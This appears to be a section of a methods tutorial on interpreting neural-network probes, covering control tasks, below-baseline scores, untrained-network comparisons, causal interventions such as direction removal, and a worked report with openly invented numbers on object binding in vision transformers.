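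The control doesn't rule out all simpler explanations. In a counting task with questions such as "How many shapes are red?", the probe could succeed by detecting objects whose colour appears in the text. None of the replacement texts mentions only the relevant objects, so the control doesn't test for this. The spatial task gives stronger evidence, because its question names a landmark, such as the green square, and the probe has to distinguish between two objects that the question doesn't name.

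### Changing words instead of patches

Researchers had already made similar controls for grammar. *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes two. The first changes the form of one word in a grammatical relation, for example from "introduced" to "introduction", so the sentence keeps its topic and nearly all its words but becomes ungrammatical. The second pairs a word with an unrelated word elsewhere in the sentence and labels the two as grammatically related.

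One study ranked the attention heads of two language models instead of training a classifier. The ranking was based on how well each head's attention linked related words, such as a verb and its subject. A head that links words only because they often occur together should also score high on the controls, so the study lowered the rank of heads that did.

The test of the new ranking used grammatical sentences in which the related words rarely occur together. The five highest-ranked heads found the right word more often than before, by 9.2 points in BERT and 4.1 points in RoBERTa. On the control sentences, incorrect links fell by 11.7 points in BERT and 12.7 points in RoBERTa.

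A high control score is easier to interpret here than in the blob experiment. Once "introduced" has become "introduction", the original verb-subject relation no longer exists, so reporting one is a mistake. In the blob experiment, the scattered pieces still lie together in one cluster, and a person might also call them one object, so answering "same" for two of them is not obviously wrong.

### Scores below the baseline

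A probe can score below the baseline if a cue that helped during training points to the wrong answer in the control set. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes probes trained to recognise ten kinds of object in small images whose texture also predicted the class. The test images paired an object from one class with the texture of another.

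When texture was a weak cue in training, the probes classified the object correctly in 56.9% of these images. When texture predicted the class perfectly in training, accuracy on the object was only 11.4%, close to the 10% chance level, because the probes had learned to rely on texture and predicted the texture's class in 85.5% of the images. In another condition, with degraded training images and a predictive texture, accuracy on the object fell to 5.6%.

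*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports that probes trained to detect likely text could also identify true statements when truth and likelihood were positively correlated, but did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tended to be less likely.

In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes trained on simple statements about cities and countries ranked negated statements in the wrong order. The separation between true and false statements was −1.28 standard deviations for one language model and −1.43 for another, where a negative value means the order was reversed. Yet other probes separated the true negated statements from the false ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1. The original probes had apparently learned whether a city and a country belong together and ignored the word "not".

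Accuracy can fall below the baseline because a probe's scores have shifted, even if no cue has reversed. In the photographs used by Li and colleagues, 72.6% of pairs lie on different objects. If an alteration raised all of a probe's scores above the threshold for "same", the probe would label every pair "same" and its accuracy would fall to 27.4%, even if it still ranked every same-object pair above every different-object pair. Its AUC would then be 1, whereas a reversed cue would push the AUC below 0.5.

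## Deciding what the result supports

Probe accuracy above the majority-class baseline is enough to support only the weakest claim, that the label is predictable. Stronger claims, up to the claim that the network uses the property, need more comparisons.

### Five claims and their comparisons

| Claim | Comparison it needs | Result that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The label is predictable from the activations | Majority-class baseline, overall and within groups | The interval for the difference includes zero |
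| The representation adds to simple cues | A predictor given all the listed cues, and matched pairs | The cues predict the label as well as the probe does |
| Training produced this | The same probe on an untrained network | The untrained network scores about as high |
| The representation encodes the property itself | A control task, a control set, and tests in which the property changes but the cues don't | The probe's answers follow the cues |
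| The network uses it | A change to the activations, with a control change of equal size | Both changes have the same effect |

Showing that training produced an ability requires comparison with an untrained network, even if several trained ones are available. Li and colleagues call binding an acquired ability partly because MAE scored much lower than DINOv2. Both networks are trained, so that comparison shows at most that the kind of training matters. *Objects as Addresses* includes a more direct test, with an untrained network. The researchers compute five numbers from each patch's query in one DINOv2 head. These numbers, called the patch's "spatial request", describe the region of the image it tends to read from. On matched pairs from VOC, the similarity of two patches' requests has an AUC of 0.872 in DINOv2 and 0.517 in an untrained network, so training produced nearly all of the signal.

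The claims are not strictly ordered. A network can encode a property without having learned to do so in training, because even an untrained network can encode a property that is easy to read from its input, such as a patch's position.

Showing that a representation encodes the property itself is hardest, because some unlisted cue could always explain the score. For example, in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) study π0.5, a network that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. They train linear probes to predict how much of the task remains. On ordinary demonstrations, a probe on an early layer explains 95% of the variation in this quantity, a result they call weak decodability.

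A property is strongly decodable only if the probe responds correctly when researchers change an input that the property depends on. In one test, researchers replaced the object named in the instruction, so that a robot moving a pear was now supposed to move an apple. The probe's output should have indicated almost no progress on the new task, but it hardly changed. The probe had probably learned to predict progress from the images alone.

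They then trained another probe at a later layer, with swapped instructions labelled "no progress" in the training data. This probe did respond to swaps but explained only 33% of the variation on ordinary demonstrations. Because all the swapped instructions had the same label, it may have learned only to detect a mismatch between the instruction and the scene.

A similar test for IsSameObject would leave two patches unchanged and alter the image between them. If a researcher cuts a blob in two between the patches, the correct label changes from "same" to "different", but the patches' colours and the distance between them stay the same. A probe that relied on those cues would give the same answer before and after the cut.

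### How much of the representation follows the property

Even a probe that passes all these tests doesn't show that the property is a major part of the representation. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) point out in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property from a large enough set of random features. In their simulation, an untrained network with about 100 units was enough for a linear probe to recover two hidden coordinates almost perfectly.

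They therefore also predict the activations from the property. Suppose an activation vector has 1,000 independent numbers with equal variance, and one of them equals the property. A probe can then predict the property perfectly, but the property explains only 0.1% of the variance in the vector.

In the simulation with 1,024 units, the coordinates could be predicted perfectly from either of two trained networks, but they explained 99% of the variance in one network's activations and 78% in the other's. The two networks were trained the same way, except that the first had a penalty on large weights.

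Kutluozen and colleagues also tested DINOv3-Base on computer-drawn scenes of people and animals. Linear probes explained 88% of the variance in the figures' positions, while the positions explained 18% of the variance in the activations, compared with 2% when the network had random weights. Probes predicted the positions more accurately from larger DINOv3 networks, but the positions explained a smaller share of the variance in those networks' activations.

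In another test, they trained the probe on scenes drawn in one style and applied it to scenes drawn in another. The correlation between predicted and real positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. The trained network's advantage therefore did not depend on the drawing style.

A property can be encoded even if its reverse score is low, since a few directions out of a thousand may be enough. But a probe's accuracy alone supports only the claim that the property is decodable, not that it is one of the main axes of the representation. The reverse test would need adapting for IsSameObject, because each label describes a pair of patches while each vector represents a single patch.

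### Conflicting results for MAE

Four studies report very different results for MAE, the network that learned to fill in hidden patches.

| Study | Network | Test pairs | Method | Score | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | MAE-Large | Random pairs from ADE20K photographs | Quadratic probe, best of all layers | 76.3% accuracy | 72.6% |
| Singal | MAE-Large | Pairs from COCO photographs | One probe on one layer | AUC 0.54 | 0.5 |
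| Tartaglini and Lepori | MAE-Base | Pairs from two identical blobs | Quadratic probe, best of all layers | 99.0% accuracy | 50.1% |
| *Objects as Addresses* | MAE-Base | Same-category pairs with matched offsets, VOC | Attention weights of one selected head | AUC 0.812 | 0.5 |

Li and colleagues describe binding in MAE as poor, and Singal concludes that MAE has no binding signal whose decay with distance could be measured. Yet MAE scores highest of all seven networks on blobs and of all eight on the matched VOC pairs.

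Some of the disagreement may come from the images. The blobs have plain colours and clear outlines, while photographs have textures, shadows and objects made of dissimilar parts. MAE's training may suit the blob task particularly well, because filling in hidden patches requires extending outlines from the visible patches. The blob result shows that MAE-Base can separate simple shapes, but this ability may not carry over to photographs.

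The matched pairs come from photographs, but they test something different from the ADE20K pairs. A network that encodes category well can score high on random ADE20K pairs without separating individuals. Category can't help it on matched pairs, because both members of a pair always share one. If MAE-Large encoded category poorly and individuals well, it would do badly on ADE20K and well on matched pairs. None of the studies tests this directly.

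Both photograph scores for MAE-Large are low, but one is slightly better than the other. The type of image could also explain this difference, since a probe can learn to use image type from random pairs but not from Singal's balanced pairs.

The readouts and layers also differ. Li and colleagues' best MAE layer is 13% of the way through the network, while the strongest heads in *Objects as Addresses* are in the last layers. Singal describes the single-layer test as a targeted check, not a full comparison. A selected attention head uses a few directions of the representation that the network learned for comparing patches, while a probe has to find useful directions from its training labels.

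The mathematics of attention makes this difference clearer. A head's query–key score, averaged over both directions, is

½(qᵢᵀkⱼ + qⱼᵀkᵢ) = hᵢᵀWhⱼ, with W = ½(W_QᵀW_K + W_KᵀW_Q)

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the two patches' normalised vectors, q and k are their queries and keys, and W_Q and W_K are the head's own weights. Apart from the normalisation and some constants, this is a symmetric quadratic probe. In MAE-Base, the best such score has an AUC of 0.794 on matched VOC pairs and 0.742 on COCO. At least one set of weights for a quadratic probe therefore works well on MAE-Base, and the network learned it without object labels. The researchers used labels only to choose the head.

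This shows why a score near the baseline is weak evidence of absence, though it doesn't prove that MAE-Large contains equally good weights. The probe may have had too little data, the wrong layer or a test that rewards other information. Michalkiewicz and colleagues found that the readout matters too, since their probes did well on a localized readout of a frozen network but almost failed on global vectors from it.

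A low score can also come from a mistake, such as patch vectors in a different order than the labels. MAE hides random patches during training, and this masking has to be off during probing. Nothing in the two studies suggests that it was left on. A simple way to check for such mistakes is to train a second probe to predict each patch's position. If even that probe fails in an early layer, the data are probably misaligned.

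The ADE20K result shows only that a quadratic probe trained on random pairs recovered little about IsSameObject from MAE-Large. Deciding whether MAE encodes individual objects less well than DINOv2 would require running the same tests on networks of the same size, with new quadratic probes trained on matched pairs at every layer.

### Testing whether the network uses the information

None of the comparisons so far shows that later layers use the information a probe decodes. Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.16 to 0.20 between their probe's scores and the next layer's attention weights, which they interpret as a sign of use. But the attention weights could depend on something else correlated with IsSameObject, such as similar appearance. Testing whether later layers use the information requires changing the activations and measuring the effect on the network.

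Li and colleagues used the trained probe's weights to extract a "binding component" from each patch vector at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, then shuffled these components among the patches of an image. In a second experiment, they used the correct object masks to move each patch's component towards the average for its object.

They measured the effect on two segmentation tasks. Semantic segmentation labels each patch with a category, and instance segmentation also separates individual objects. The score, mIoU, is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by their combined area, then averaged. The last column shows the network's own training loss, where lower is better.

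| Change at layer 18 | Semantic mIoU | Instance mIoU | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14% | 35.14% | 0.6182 |
| Half of the components shuffled | 41.03% | 31.39% | 0.6591 |
| All components shuffled | 39.20% | 28.19% | 0.6749 |
| Components moved halfway to the object's average | 44.91% | 36.37% | – |
| Components replaced by the object's average | 43.59% | 37.02% | – |

Complete shuffling lowers the instance score by 20% and the semantic score by 11%. We would expect this pattern if the component carried information about individual objects. However, Li and colleagues say they do not establish a causal relationship between binding and performance on other tasks. They also assume that the probe splits each vector cleanly into features and binding, and they test only segmentation.

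The most important missing control is shuffling a random component of equal size. Shuffling any large part of the patch vectors would mix up information about category and position, and that alone could harm segmentation and raise the training loss. Without this control, we can't attribute the 6.95-point drop in instance mIoU or the rise in training loss to binding.

The segmentation scores also come from new linear classifiers that Li and colleagues trained on the altered network's output. This is again a kind of probing, because the scores measure what a new classifier can extract. The gain from the correct masks also has a simpler explanation, since those masks supply part of the answer.

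### Comparing an intervention with random ones

Tartaglini and Lepori include a random control. They first look for attention heads that respond to continuous outlines. They slide one border patch of a blob along a path, measure how strongly its neighbours attend to it, and compare that with how strongly they attend to a rotated copy, which has the same pixels but breaks the outline. In some heads, mostly in the first four layers, attention is much stronger when the outline is continuous.

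For each layer they probe, they replace the outputs of the five most responsive earlier heads with their averages and measure the loss in probe accuracy. If these heads help bind patches through continuity, the loss should be larger on intact shapes than on scrambled ones. They compare this difference with results for 20 random sets that have the same number of heads per layer.

The chosen heads usually have a more specific effect than random ones in at least one layer of each network. This test is easy to pass by chance, because Tartaglini and Lepori plot the middle half of the random results, and a set with no special role would land above that range a quarter of the time. Over 12 independent layers, it would do so at least once with 97% probability. Real layers are not independent, so the true figure is lower. But some random sets probably include heads that respond to outlines, which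 makes the comparison harder to pass. Tartaglini and Lepori call the results "positive, but somewhat preliminary".

The outcome measure is the probe's accuracy, so the experiment can show that certain heads help build the information the probe reads, but not that the network later uses it.

*Objects as Addresses* tests the effect on attention itself. In each of 215 photographs of several people, the researchers take a patch on person A and make the smallest change to its query that gives it the spatial request of a patch on person B. As a control, they change the query by the same amount in random directions that leave its spatial request unchanged, and average five such controls per photograph.

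The table shows the attention on person B minus the attention on person A. The two later heads also distinguish individuals well.

| Head in DINOv2-Base | No edit | Request from person B | Equal-size control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited head, layer 10 | −0.504 | +0.222 | −0.493 |
| Later head, layer 11 | −0.361 | −0.251 | −0.360 |
| Later head, layer 12 | −0.280 | −0.242 | −0.280 |

The swap moves the edited head's attention from A to B, while an equally large random change has almost no effect. Swapping in the request from another patch on person A leaves the head's attention on A. These results are good evidence that the spatial request controls where this head attends.

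The later heads still favor person A, so the edit does not reassign the patch to person B throughout the network. Since the researchers edited only one query in one head, a small effect on later heads is unsurprising. They did not test whether the edit changes the network's performance on any task.

The same edit works in MAE-Base, where it changes the difference in attention from −0.39 to +0.16. With the control, the difference is −0.38. Information about individuals therefore affects attention in MAE-Base, even though probes on MAE-Large recovered little such information.

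### Why removing one direction is not enough

A common test of use is to remove the direction that a linear probe found. If w is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, the altered activation is

h′ = h − (h·w)w

Researchers then run the rest of the network and measure its accuracy. They often take a large drop as evidence that the network depends on the property, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't.

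Jiang shows with a two-number example that neither conclusion follows. Suppose a network stores a property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing the probe's direction gives h′ = (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y perfectly. If the network uses the first copy, its accuracy collapses, and if it uses the second, nothing changes. In both cases h′ still contains y, so the experiment does not test whether the network can work without it.

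The same thing happened in Jiang's small networks trained on artificial tasks. In a transformer that tracks bracket depth, probe accuracy was 100% both before removing the direction and after removing it and retraining the probe. Removing the direction still reduced the network's accuracy on the task by close to a third.

In a better test, researchers fit a probe, remove its direction, fit a new probe to what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance. They then delete all the collected directions from the running network and compare the damage with the damage from deleting an equal number of random directions.

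For the parity and S₃ tasks, removing one direction had eliminated at most 4.9% of the networks' accuracy above chance, so the information had seemed irrelevant. But it turned out to be essential. Removing the whole set of directions eliminated between 78% and 98% of that accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated at most 3.9%.

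The random control matters more when the set of removed directions is large. In the bracket task, Jiang removed 100 of the 128 directions in the transformer's layer, which reduced its accuracy above chance by 93%. But removing 100 random directions reduced it by 59%. With 32 directions, the reductions were 83% and 4%, which is a much clearer result.

This method removes only information that a linear probe can read, so the network may still have the property in another form. That limit is especially important for IsSameObject, because a linear probe can't compare two patches and would fall to chance long before the information about shared objects was gone. Researchers would have to retrain a quadratic probe after each removal. Li and colleagues' shuffling needs the same check, since a new quadratic probe might still recover IsSameObject from the shuffled vectors.

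### Decodable directions that do not drive behaviour

Researchers can also add information instead of removing it. Bhardwaj and colleagues did this with the robot network by shifting the activations at its first language layer along the probe's direction, so that the probe's estimate of progress rose by 20%. If the network used this direction, the increase should also have appeared in later layers, and the robot's next action should have looked like one from later in the task. But the probes on later layers gave the same output as before, and the actions did not match those from later in the task.

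The result supports the claim that pushing along this direction at this layer does not steer the robot. It doesn't rule out that the network uses progress. The camera images still showed the earlier scene, so we wouldn't expect a network that combines progress with the robot's actual position to produce the later action.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) illustrates this limit with language models that answer medical questions. Adding a fixed direction did not correct the models' errors, but erasing the decodable information lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, so the information was connected to the models' answers.

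A probe can also depend on different parts of a representation than the network does. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studies a probe that detects true statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B. The researchers split the activations into thousands of learned features and ranked them twice, by how closely they align with the probe's direction and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer is to them. Removing 16 features that rank high on both lists changed 13.0% of the answers. Removing 16 that rank high only on the probe list changed 6.1%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1.0%. The probe-only features had the largest effect on the probe's output, so their importance to the probe poorly predicted their importance to the model.

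### A worked report

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher studies a vision transformer that classifies photographs and wants to know whether it encodes IsSameObject. The researcher chooses a layer using separate development images, then trains quadratic probes and tests them on 1,000 new photographs. The main probe is 88.0% accurate on natural pairs (95% interval 87.2% to 88.8%). A probe trained and tested on pairs matched for category and offset has an average AUC across images of 0.74 (0.72 to 0.76).

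To test whether the network uses the probed information, the researcher removes 40 directions from the layer. A quadratic probe retrained after the removal has an AUC of 0.51 on matched pairs, and the network's classification accuracy falls by 4.8 points. The researcher computes all intervals by resampling whole images, using the same resamples for both scores in each comparison.

| Comparison | Study result | Baseline or control (95% interval) | Difference (95% interval) | What the author may write |
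|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-class baseline, natural pairs | 88.0% | 71.0% (69.8 to 72.2) | 17.0 points (15.9 to 18.1) | IsSameObject is predictable from this layer's activations. |
| Nearness, colour and category together, natural pairs | 88.0% | 83.5% (82.6 to 84.4) | 4.5 points (3.8 to 5.2) | The activations predict it better than these three cues combined. |
| Control task with arbitrary labels for locations | 88.0% | 76.0% (75.1 to 76.9) | 12.0 points (11.0 to 13.0) | The probe learns the real labels much better than arbitrary labels for locations. |
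| Nearness and colour, matched pairs | 0.74 | 0.51 (0.50 to 0.52) | 0.23 (0.21 to 0.25) | The activations help separate objects of the same category, beyond nearness and colour. |
| Untrained network, matched pairs | 0.74 | 0.55 (0.53 to 0.57) | 0.19 (0.16 to 0.22) | Training produced most of this ability. |
| Control set with scrambled outlines, matched pairs | 0.74 | 0.66 (0.64 to 0.68) | 0.08 (0.06 to 0.10) | The probe does better when outlines are intact, but does not depend on them entirely. |
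| Loss in classification accuracy, 40 random directions of equal size | 4.8 points | 4.3 points (3.2 to 5.4) | 0.5 points (−0.6 to 1.6) | We did not find that classification depends on these directions more than on random ones. |

On natural pairs, the probe beats the majority-class baseline by 17 points, but a predictor with three simple cues beats it by 12.5. The matched pairs are better evidence that the network separates individual objects, even though an AUC of 0.74 is less impressive than an accuracy of 88%.

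The last row is inconclusive. The interval includes zero, but also an extra loss of 1.6 points, a third of the total drop, so the result doesn't rule out that the network uses the information. A larger test set might reveal a small effect, and other tasks, such as counting objects, might depend on the information more than classification does.

In the abstract, the author could write: "Training gives this layer information that helps distinguish objects of the same category, beyond what nearness and colour provide. We found no clear evidence that the network uses it for classification." Writing that the network "binds objects" would suggest that it uses the information, which this experiment does not show.
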